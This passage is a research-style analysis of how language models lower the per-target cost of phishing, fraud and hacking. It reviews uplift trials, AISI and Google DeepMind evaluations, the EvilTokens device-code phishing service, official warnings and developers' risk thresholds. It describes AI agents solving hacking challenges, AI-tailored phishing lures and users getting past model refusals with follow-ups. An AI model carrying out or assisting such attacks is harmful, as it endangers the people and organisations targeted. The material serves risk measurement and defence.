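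The judge model's scores correlated closely with the human ratings (0.89), but the humans were also judging only persuasiveness, and nobody was trying to fool them. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 might help attackers scale up moderately persuasive phishing, though the simulation measured neither clicks nor cost. It also had no research stage, because the victims were invented and the attacker did not have to find out anything about them. In the 101-person phishing experiment, research took 70% of the time needed to tailor an email by hand (own calculation).

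### What a null result means

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much more careful trial. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

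The researchers registered their main outcome in advance. Two couriers collected samples from both groups and mixed them, so the staff assessing them did not know who had used a model. The analysis counted people who dropped out as failures, since leaving them out could have made one group look better than it was. An ethics board approved the protocol, and outside advisers reviewed the risks of publishing the results.

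Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The trial did not detect an effect, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them would succeed. Detecting that difference with 90% probability would have required about 75 people per group. At the success rate they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% probability would take roughly 425 people per group (own calculation).

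People with models did better on other measures. On the cell culture task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without models, and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the model group completed the step. Those 21 results are not independent, because someone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. Still, a trial that recorded only final success would not have shown the time saved.

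Uplift also depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. Its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose about 3.4-fold (own calculation). In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the conversations from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice, which partly explains the null result. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the null result applies to the models of mid-2025 and is weak evidence about those available now.

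### Hacking and fraud tests since 2025

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the research organization RAND to run a similar trial for hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attacks from start to finish in a test environment, and a randomly chosen half had access to AI tools. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the differences in completion between the two groups were mostly too small to rule out chance.

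On the easiest attack, AI raised completion rates by 18 percentage points for novices and five for participants with technical backgrounds. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither speedup was statistically significant. Because these speeds cover only people who finished, they understate the time AI saved if it helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up.

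AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seemed to give people basic skills and the motivation to continue. Learning the basics is mainly a fixed cost for an attacker. A criminal who already knows them could save time only on carrying out the attack, where the trial found less benefit.

The result was out of date by June 2026, when Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Anthropic's Claude Code had solved every challenge from the trial in under an hour each. The fees totaled less than $20. The human participants had eight hours, which would cost about $44 per person even at the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour in the phishing profit model (own calculation). The $20 excludes the labor of the person who occasionally dealt with stuck processes,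 but Sperisen and colleagues describe that work as minimal.

The agents' success also shows that a trial of people using chatbots can miss a fall in cost. The trial measured how much a model helped a person do the work, but within months a person could leave nearly all of it to the model.

*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a different result from a hacking contest in which 120 teams using AI agents competed against 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Experienced teams were more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. The contest was not a randomized trial, so the teams that used AI may also have differed in other ways. RAND's randomized trial is better evidence about novices, though the advantage it measured for them was also uncertain.

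For fraud, AISI tested models without human operators. Evaluators used a series of prompts to ask models for help with romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of a chief executive (Mai, 2026). AISI wrote the prompts from the viewpoint of three kinds of attackers, including people without technical skills. Mai classed 88.5% of the responses as low on actionability, meaning they gave a criminal little to act on.

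That is reassuring about the use of models as advisers on crime. But the scam-compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT for routine writing, because the syndicate already knew how to run the scam. A model that gives poor criminal advice can still reduce the labor each conversation takes.

### The first target and the hundredth

The main outcome of these trials is usually whether a person finishes a task once. This helps estimate how many new people could become attackers, which also affects the amount of crime, but it reveals little about how many victims each attacker can target. An experienced fraudster can already write a convincing email, so a model can't raise that person's completion rate, but it might cut the time per email from half an hour to a few minutes.

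Even time measurements can mislead if they cover only the first target. The table uses the working times from the 101-person experiment, plus an invented five hours for the attacker to set up a model-based process (own calculations).

| | By hand | Model with human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | None | 5 hours |
| Labor per target | 34 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Total for 1 target | 34 minutes | 5 hours 3 minutes |
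| Total for 10 targets | 5.6 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Total for 100 targets | 56 hours | 9.5 hours |

In a trial with one target, the model would make an attacker nine times slower, but with 100 targets it would make the attacker almost six times faster. Most of the time spent on the first target is fixed and doesn't grow with the number of targets, so researchers need to test more targets to measure how much time each one adds.

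The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists a related question as unresolved: how to define uplift that accumulates across many novice attackers, as opposed to uplift that lets one actor carry out a single large attack.

### How Google DeepMind priced an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that AI's main danger in hacking is that it could sharply reduce the cost of attack stages that used to require much time or skill. They propose tracking a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of goods.

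To choose the basket, Google DeepMind's researchers examined over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, involving more than 20 countries, along with Google's data on other incidents. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that overload a website with traffic. They favored types that were common, caused serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

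They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take up much of an attacker's resources. They used incident records and also asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the 2017 theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax. The experts estimated how many days each stage would take a Google security specialist of median skill without AI, and what the attacker would have to buy. They could revise their estimates after seeing a colleague's reasoning.

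The researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10% of the total. At 2,000 working hours a year, the salary is $250 an hour, about 46 times the Russian wage in the phishing profit model (own calculation). The dollar amounts would greatly overstate the costs for many criminals. Each stage's share of the total is more useful, because a different wage changes it little if most of the cost is labor.

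These shares each describe one complete attack and do not separate the attacker's one-time costs from the costs each victim adds. The last column of the table shows how much this matters, assuming that the attacker prepares one set of tools for 100 targets and repeats every other stage in full for each target (own calculations).

| Stage | Average share of cost, one attack | Average cost | Share of cost with 100 targets |
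|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 19% | $44,800 | 36% |
| Preparing the tools | 36% | $206,700 | 2% |
| Delivering them | 8% | $15,800 | 13% |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | $19,300 | 16% |
| Installing software to keep access | 3% | $8,300 | 7% |
| Controlling it remotely | 6% | $17,300 | 14% |
| Achieving the goal, such as theft | 18% | $525,000 | 13% |

The $525,000 average for the final stage comes largely from SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign. The last column uses the average without SolarWinds, which is $16,500.

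For an attack on one target, preparing the tools is the largest cost, and a model that halved it would save the attacker about 18% of the total. With 100 targets, halving that cost would save less than 1%, while halving the cost of research would save 18%. An evaluator studying how AI affects attacks on many victims should therefore test different stages from one concerned about a single disaster.

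Real attacks fall between these cases, because research on one company can help with the next, while some tools work on only one target. Stuxnet, an extreme example, was made for particular equipment. The 13 attacks were also chosen for their exceptional impact, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of ordinary fraud.

### From solved puzzles to money saved

For each bottleneck in the framework, Rodriguez and colleagues propose testing how far a model reduces the cost. They suggest measuring how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the attacker still needs, and whether the model can repeat the task across several targets, which is the measure closest to per-target cost. They would combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model.

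The published results are narrower, covering an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges from the testing company Pattern Labs. The model could use up to 30 commands per challenge. Pattern Labs had kept the challenges private, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. It solved 11, including four of the 28 rated medium and one of the 12 rated hard.

| Skill | Success rate |
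|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

The paper includes a color-coded chart of possible savings at each stage, but no dollar estimates, combined score or formula for converting success rates into savings. Estimating how much a solved puzzle would save an attacker is therefore a matter of judgment.

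One simple approach is to assume that the attacker tries the model first and does the work by hand if it fails. Let h be the cost of doing the stage by hand, s the model's success rate, and a the cost of trying the model and checking its work. The expected cost is then

a + (1 − s) × h

and the attempt saves money whenever a is less than s × h. At an 11% success rate, the attacker saves at most 11% of the cost of research. That is about $5,000 for an average attack in the expert survey, but only 24 cents for a phishing email that takes $2.14 of research by hand. Even so, 24 cents is more than the four cents that the phishing researchers paid in model fees (own calculations). A model that fails most of the time can be worth trying if each attempt is cheap and the attacker can easily recognize failure.

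Applying this to every stage gives a rough version of the missing score. If malware development stands in for preparing the tools, avoiding detection stands in for keeping and controlling access, and the model's fees are negligible, Gemini 2.0 Flash would save about 17% of the cost of an average attack (own calculation). But solving 11% of a set of puzzles doesn't necessarily mean doing 11% of the work. If every part of a stage has to succeed and a person must redo the whole stage after a failure, the model may save nothing. If it handles the most tedious parts, it may save much more.

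Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not give them breakthrough abilities. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, likewise wrote that models were unlikely to enable breakthroughs "in isolation." The 50 challenges support the claim about breakthroughs better than the claim about speed and scale, because success rates don't measure speed or the cost of repeating an attack. The records of real misuse are better evidence for the claim about speed and scale, and later cases of fraud and extortion fit it.

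*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses an adapted version of the framework's diagram of attack stages, but the cost estimates would be more useful for deciding which victims need more protection.

### Tests with a spending limit

Gemini 2.0 Flash is now far behind the best models. On December 2, 2026, Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reported that two OpenAI models had completed an AISI test that simulates the network of a company with sensitive commercial research. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, identifies them as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Once several models can pass the hardest available test, evaluators can still distinguish between them by the price of passing.

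AISI has begun to include spending in its tests. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Newer models did better than older ones with the same limit.

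Using ten times the tokens for 1.59 times the progress means each unit of progress takes about 6.3 times as many tokens (own calculation). An attacker with one valuable target may accept that, because a partial attack earns nothing. An attacker with many possible targets might do better to use the smaller token budget on each of ten networks and keep whichever ones prove easy. Evaluators would overlook that strategy if a test reported only the best result at the highest budget.

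AISI also estimates models' "time horizons," the length of tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

This measure combines labor, reliability and a spending limit, so it can give a rough cost. At $15 per million tokens, an attempt costs at most $37.50, or about $47 per success at 80% reliability. That is less than the cost of 46 minutes of work by the $62-an-hour engineer in the phishing profit model (own calculations). The model is cheaper for any task within the horizon that would take this engineer longer, provided the attacker can tell when it has failed. This figure covers doing a task once.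 Attacking a second, similar network might cost much less, because the attacker can reuse findings from the first attack.

Sperisen and colleagues saw an extreme case of such reuse when one model saved time and money by using changes that an earlier model had left on the same target. This is a reason for evaluators to reset each target between attempts, unless they want to measure repeat attacks.

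### A trial that measures per-target cost

To measure per-target cost directly, researchers could randomly assign experienced operators to two groups. Both would have ordinary tools such as search engines and email software, and one would also have a language model. Each operator would send tailored messages to one volunteer, then to nine more, then to another 90.

The researchers would log each operator's minutes and spending separately for setup, research, writing, checking, sending and any follow-up. The costs of setup and the first batch would show what it takes to get started. Dividing the final batch's cost by 90 would give the per-target cost at that scale. If the per-target cost kept falling within the batch, they could report a cost curve instead of a single number.

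The per-target cost of an attack includes human time as well as model fees. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues recorded tokens and computing time for 105 emails from each of five models, which is enough to calculate the fees but not the cost of the labor needed to collect data or correct mistakes. When a model costs cents per target, even one minute of a person's time can be the largest part of the total cost.

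Operators in both groups should be free to reuse text, as the human experts in the 101-person experiment did. Requiring the manual group to start from scratch each time would exaggerate the savings from AI. Researchers could assign volunteers from one profession to some operators and volunteers from a mix of professions to others, to find out when tailoring by hand becomes expensive.

The comparison also has to hold success at a stated level, because a lower cost per message is no advantage if nobody responds. A reviewer who doesn't know which group wrote a message could reject it if it describes the wrong person or contains false details, and the operator would have to spend time fixing it. The researchers would then check that click rates in the two groups were close, say within five percentage points. If they differed by more, cost per click would be the fairer comparison.

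Studies need to measure the effect of safeguards separately. Hong and colleagues turned off the models' safety classifiers, while half of the AI users in RAND's hacking trial met refusals, and 40% of those users needed at least three follow-ups. A refusal that delays an operator once adds to the fixed cost, but one that recurs with every target raises the per-target cost and does much more to protect people against mass attacks. Testing the same model with and without its safeguards would show which kind of delay they cause.

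### Operators, recipients and consent

Researchers need enough operators to measure cost precisely and enough recipients to measure success precisely. If an operator's costs typically differ from the group's median by a factor of 2.2, each group needs about 28 operators for a 90% chance of detecting that a model halves per-target cost. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 270 per group, while a fall as large as the 92% in the 101-person experiment would be obvious with far fewer than 28 (own calculations).

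If about 10% of people click and every message is independent, a trial needs roughly 760 recipients per group to show that the model group's click rate is at most five percentage points lower than the other group's. But messages by the same operator have similar strengths and weaknesses. If each operator writes to 100 recipients, even a weak correlation of 0.02 between an operator's messages would triple the requirement to about 2,300. A group of 28 operators would reach 2,800 (own calculations). If half of recipients clicked, as in the 101-person experiment, the researchers would need nearly three times as many recipients.

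The whole trial would involve 56 operators and 5,600 recipients, compared with 7,741 employees in the university field experiment. Based on the working times in the earlier table, the operators would spend about 1,830 hours, which would cost about $63,000 at the American wage of $34.55 an hour. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory (own calculations).

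Some operators will quit, probably more in the manual group, which faces 56 hours of repetitive work. If the slowest manual operators leave, manual work will look cheaper than it is. Recruiting about 35 operators per group would allow for a fifth dropping out. The researchers should also include the partial records of those who leave.

Consent is the harder problem. Francia and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because participants knew the phishing was simulated. Volunteers could instead agree to receive deceptive messages at unannounced times over several months. Agreeing to this would still make them more careful, perhaps not equally so with both kinds of message, but nobody would be deceived without having consented.

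The operators should see only information that volunteers have supplied or approved for the trial. A closed mail system could keep messages from reaching anyone else, and links could lead to a harmless page that collects no passwords or payments. Afterward, the researchers would explain every deception to the volunteers. Gressel and colleagues took similar precautions in their romance-scam experiment, which they limited to a week partly to keep volunteers from becoming emotionally attached.

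A trial could also teach its operators how to attack people at scale. Hiring professional security testers would reduce this risk, since they already have most of the skills. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR3* (2025), a US intelligence research project, set a precedent by recording the behavior of 20 such testers as each worked for two eight-hour days on a simulated company network. Researchers running a cost trial could publish the minutes and dollars spent on each stage while withholding the messages, prompts and software.

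Researchers could measure part of the cost without deceiving anyone by having operators write tailored invitations to real events. Like attackers, honest recruiters and conference organizers research people and write to them about their work. AISI has already randomized access to AI among 500 people doing ordinary work tasks to measure productivity. A trial with honest invitations would not measure model refusals or the work of turning a reply into money, but it would measure the research and writing that used to make tailoring expensive.

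New models will appear before any such trial is published, but the manual group's times should change slowly, so the researchers could keep them as a baseline and repeat only the model group's work. With 28 operators, each repetition would take about 270 hours and cost about $9,200 in wages (own calculation), though it would need new volunteers to receive the messages.

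## What criminals have done as tailoring got cheaper

Criminals use language models to tailor attacks, and some sell tools that do the tailoring for others. British and American authorities reported a wave of AI-assisted attacks in late 2026. It is much less clear whether this has increased total crime, because criminals who adopt AI may be committing the same crimes with a new tool. Older research on spam and bank theft suggests that when messages get cheaper, crime grows less than the drop in price would imply.

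### A subscription to tailored phishing

EvilTokens is a phishing service that its developers advertise on Telegram. Huntress, a security firm that monitors business accounts, linked it to a campaign that hit 344 organizations in five countries over 16 days in March 2026.

The service uses device-code phishing. The attacker starts signing in to a Microsoft account, then uses an email to persuade the victim to approve the sign-in. The victim does this by entering a code on Microsoft's real website, as people do when they connect a streaming service to a television. The attacker then has access without a password.

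The emails were tailored to the recipients' work. Some invited them to bid on construction projects and others imitated document-signing requests, all with real company names. Once inside an account, the software could search the victim's email, calendar and documents, then draft a wire transfer request in the victim's style. Jamie Levy of Huntress said this used to take a person hours and now takes minutes.

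Huntress puts the price of the EvilTokens phishing service at about $1,500 plus a $500 maintenance fee, while SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) mentions subscriptions from $600 to $1,500. Heiding and colleagues assumed that an attacker would spend $16,120 to build a phishing tool. If an equally good one cost $2,000, the number of targets needed to break even at their median conversion rate would fall from 10,213 to about 1,270 (own calculation). The developers pay the fixed cost once and spread it across their customers, which most helps criminals with few targets.

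### What grew by 1,380%

Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reports that device-code phishing rose 1,380% between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. That is almost 15 times as much. If Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose to about 22 times its earlier level, because the later period is two months shorter (own calculations for both multiples).

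The figure covers device-code phishing in general, including attacks that used services other than EvilTokens. SC Media, relaying another outlet's story, attributed the whole increase to EvilTokens and said AI was largely responsible.

The rise may have other causes. Device-code phishing gets around multi-factor authentication, the extra sign-in step that protects an account when someone steals its password, so it appeals to criminals whether or not they use AI. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* notes that several services, including one called Kali365, have spread the technique further by offering it. A large percentage increase can also reflect a small starting number. For example, going from 10 attacks to 148 is a rise of 1,380%.

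Huntress found no two identical lures across the 344 organizations. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reported this as a sign that the attackers had used generative AI to personalize their messages. The lack of duplicates is weak evidence on its own, because an ordinary mail-merge program can put a different name and project into every email.

The sellers provide better evidence. They advertised AI features for tailoring lures and finding victims with access to large sums, though they have a reason to exaggerate. According to Cisco Talos, a security research group, Microsoft also identified AI-personalized lures in the campaign and found significantly higher success rates than in earlier device-code attacks. AI very likely wrote many of the emails, but the higher success rates could come from the lures, technical improvements to the service, or both.

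EvilTokens' developers announced the AI tools in a product update. Comparing their customers' success rates before and after that update would test AI's effect better than tracking the overall growth of device-code phishing.

### Official warnings in late 2026

The official statements of late 2026 are mostly about break-ins rather than phishing. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using AI agents that search a network for weaknesses and try to exploit them. Security testers had developed such tools to find flaws before criminals did.

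The NCSC described these attacks as fast, persistent and cheap to run at scale, partly because attackers could use open models or buy access from illegal resellers. It also said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the agents' tools added nothing to what a typical attacker could already do, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. A fall in per-target cost should produce this pattern. Searching one more network thoroughly used to take a skilled person hours, so many organizations could leave an old weakness unrepaired without anyone finding it.

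On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the FBI gave no count of incidents and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The closest thing to a measure of adoption is a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet. ARTEX is the tool at the center of the FBI's warning, and 90% of the panels (own calculation) first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub stopped hosting it in October. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers, so the count is a better measure of how widely the tool has spread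 than of how often criminals use it.

Other reports from the same months make the "marked rise" harder to interpret. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 3 that experts still had not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found. These statements are compatible with the NCSC's if the rise was too recent to appear in the totals, or if attackers who were already active switched to AI.

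Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks one year, none with AI, and 1,000 the next, 400 of them with AI. Reports of AI-assisted attacks would rise from zero to 400 while the amount of crime stayed the same. To measure AI's effect, investigators would need to know how many of the 400 would have happened anyway, which the official warnings don't cover.

### Fraud losses before and after ChatGPT

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts losses that people and companies report to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The growth rates below are our own calculations.

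| Year | Reported losses | Growth over previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Losses grew about 2.5-fold in the two years before that and doubled in the three years after. In dollars, the largest increases came in 2024 and 2025, so AI may have contributed. But losses were already growing rapidly for other reasons, and the totals don't show how much of the later growth, if any, came from AI.

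The FBI began recording AI-related complaints only in 2025, so there is no earlier year for comparison. It received 22,364 that year, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all losses (own calculation). Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. In business email compromise, where a criminal hacks or imitates a business account to request a payment, only 1% of losses were AI-related (own calculation).

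These shares are probably too low, because victims often can't tell that a model wrote to them, as the FBI points out for investment scams. Other errors may inflate the shares, because the category covers complaints that report "AI-related information," which might include a scam that only advertised an AI trading product.

If lower conversation costs help criminals, romance scams should be among the first crimes to grow. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints of romance and similar confidence fraud rose 34% in 2025, after rising 13% in 2024 (own calculations). They grew no faster than all complaints from this age group, which rose 37% in 2025. AI may have increased every kind of fraud at once, or older people may have become more likely to report it.

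### How rarely spam led to a sale

Older research gives reasons to expect a weaker effect. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how often spam led to a sale. They infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that sent spam and changed some of its messages to link to a harmless imitation of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money. Herley used the income from this spam campaign in his comparison of mass and targeted attacks.

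| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | |
| Accepted by mail servers | 82.7 million | 24% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.013% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.27% |

Tailoring mainly raises the number of visits. If 10% of the pharmacy spam's recipients had clicked, as with the automated emails in Braunschweig, the click rate would have been about 3,300 times the actual one. If 0.27% of those visitors had then spent $100 each, each email would have brought in 2.7 cents on average. A tailored email cost three cents in Braunschweig, so the business would still have lost money (own calculations).

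Fraud can bring in much more than $100 per success, so the pharmacy's losses don't directly imply that fraud would lose money. But 0.27% is less than half the lowest conversion rate in Heiding and colleagues' profit model, which also relied on data about shoppers.

Language models ease the limit at this last stage only where more conversation helps. A model can answer a hesitant victim's questions at any hour, as romance scammers already do. It helps less when the victim has no money or the bank asks for a second confirmation.

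### Moving the money

A thief who has a bank password still has to get the money out of the account. Florêncio and Herley argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that this step, not password theft, limits how much criminals can take.

Herley explains in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that thieves use mules because banks can reverse most transfers once someone discovers the fraud. The thief sends the money to a mule, who forwards it, often without knowing it is stolen, by a method that nobody can reverse. A mule can do this only once or twice before transfers start to bounce.

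The number of completed thefts is then the number of accounts the gang can get into or the number of transfers its mules can make, whichever is smaller. A gang with ten mules who can each make two transfers can complete 20 thefts, whether it has 100 passwords or 10,000. Cheaper phishing would only give it more passwords it can't use. As a sign of such a surplus, Herley cites anecdotal reports that stolen logins sold for fractions of a penny for each dollar they gave access to.

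Language models ease this limit a little. They can cheaply produce the job advertisements and friendly conversation needed to recruit mules, and forged documents may help criminals open some accounts themselves. But a gang still needs accounts that banks will accept, and recruiting more mules doesn't make each account last longer.

Cryptocurrency has done more to reduce the need for money mules, because a victim can send it straight to the criminal and no bank can reverse the payment. In 2025, cryptocurrency was involved in 18% of all complaints to the FBI but 54% of the losses (own calculations). Cryptocurrency investment fraud was the largest single source of losses, at $7.2 billion. The 2012 argument about mules is therefore much weaker for scams that persuade people to send money themselves. It still applies to thefts from hijacked bank accounts and to false invoices that a company pays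 by bank transfer.

Some scammers avoid banks by sending a courier to the victim's home. In 2025, the FBI received about 725 complaints about couriers who collected gold or cash, with losses of $311.8 million. That is about $430,000 per complaint (own calculation), which easily pays for human labor on each victim, so a cheaper opening message would barely affect these scammers' profit.

### The dull work behind cybercrime

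*Cybercrime is (Often) Boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) uses interviews and criminal forums to examine the people who keep criminal services running, such as "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee. These people maintain servers and placate customers, and much of the work resembles a low-paid office job. Some operators become bored or exhausted and quit, and a service can disappear with them.

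Language models ease this limit more than the other two. They can answer customers, repair code and maintain servers, and legitimate companies already use them for all three. Most of this labor is a fixed cost of running a service, though, and reducing it won't necessarily lead to more attacks. An operator who dislikes the work, like the work-averse attacker in Allodi and colleagues' model, might attack the same number of people and work less.

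Reports of how offenders use AI also describe a lot of routine work. *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes a review of real incidents by the security firm ReliaQuest. Attackers had used AI to make phishing pages, produce password-stealing tools and improve their writing. ReliaQuest concluded that AI lets criminals do more with less effort but has not fundamentally changed how they break in. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but leave their goals mostly unchanged.

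Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they orchestrated AI rather than for their technical skill. If that holds more widely, skill in managing many automated attacks may become the scarce resource as individual tasks get cheaper.

ReliaQuest's report covers only incidents that someone detected, and Anthropic's covers only Claude users whom the company caught. Neither would include a criminal who tried a chatbot, found it useless and went back to old methods, or one who used a private model without leaving a trace. The reports show what some offenders do with AI, but not how many offenders use it or how much more crime they commit as a result.

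### Buying the missing steps

A criminal doesn't have to master every stage of an attack if other people sell the parts. EvilTokens supplies the lure, the access, the search for valuable information and the draft of the payment request. Huntress reports that some sellers of such services help new customers get started and offer loyalty discounts, and concludes that aspiring criminals now need money rather than skills.

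The budget is small compared with the possible income. Reported losses from business email compromise averaged about $123,000 per complaint in 2025, enough to pay for about 60 subscriptions at $2,000 each (own calculation). The typical payoff is probably lower, since people who lose little may not report it, but even a tenth of the reported average would pay for six subscriptions.

This is a good answer to the argument from skill and tedious labor, because one team of developers can do that work for hundreds of customers. It is less convincing about moving money. The steps that Huntress describes end with the payment request, and the customer still needs an account to receive the transfer. Criminals can pay others to provide one, but if money mules are scarce, new customers will at first mostly bid up what mules charge, and thefts will increase only as fast as recruiters can find more mules.

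The low price of a subscription supports the same conclusion. If $2,000 were all that kept capable criminals from making $123,000, far more of them would presumably have paid it already. Other obstacles, such as laundering the money and the risk of arrest, probably stop more of them. A cheaper tool could matter much more to petty criminals who expect to make a few hundred dollars.

When criminals share a service, their attacks also become easier to detect, as mass attacks are. Herley pointed out that attacks on millions of people are easy to notice and provoke a response, whereas one criminal writing to a few victims can escape attention. EvilTokens' emails were all different, but the sign-ins went through the same hosting company. Huntress noticed when a single internet address had hit 50 organizations in a week, and it then blocked the hosting company's infrastructure for more than 60,000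 customer organizations at once. The developers of such a service can move to another host, which adds to their fixed cost but doesn't raise the cost of each additional email.

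## Company risk thresholds: peak capability or cost of attack

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out the company's risk thresholds. Some early frameworks based their thresholds for hacking ability partly on how much cheaper or faster a model made an attack. By late 2026, OpenAI had dropped its numerical time test and Google DeepMind had dropped its numerical cost test. Few developers at that time had a threshold that covered fraud or phishing.

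Bringing the old tests back would do little about tailored emails, which small open-weight models already write for three cents each. Cost tests would be more useful for the stages of an attack that are still expensive and for decisions about publishing a model's weights (its learned parameters).

### What each company would have to measure

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of the frameworks in January 2026. The table paraphrases that comparison for Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. For the other two companies, it uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), along with earlier wording that the companies have since replaced (OpenAI, 2023; Google DeepMind, 2025).

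| Developer | Hacking threshold | What testers would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | An expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure falls at least tenfold | The expert's full cost with and without the model |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Operators save more than twofold in time on key hacking tasks | Working time with and without the model |
| OpenAI, current "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Which steps limit the number of attacks, and whether the model removes them |
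| OpenAI, current "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Success at the hardest tasks |
| Google DeepMind, early 2025 | The cost of high-impact attacks falls tenfold, or attacks on poorly defended organizations become drastically cheaper | The cost of a complete attack with and without the model |
| Google DeepMind, current | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The likelihood and size of the added harm |
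| Meta | The model finds flaws that would take expert teams a month or more, quickly or far below black-market prices | Human time per flaw, the model's cost and the market price |
| Microsoft "High" | The model gives less skilled attackers meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | What such attackers achieve with and without the model |
| Amazon | The model helps a moderately skilled attacker find and exploit valuable new flaws, beyond what public tools allow | The same, compared with public tools |
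| xAI | A catastrophe is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | The chance that the model leads to such an event |

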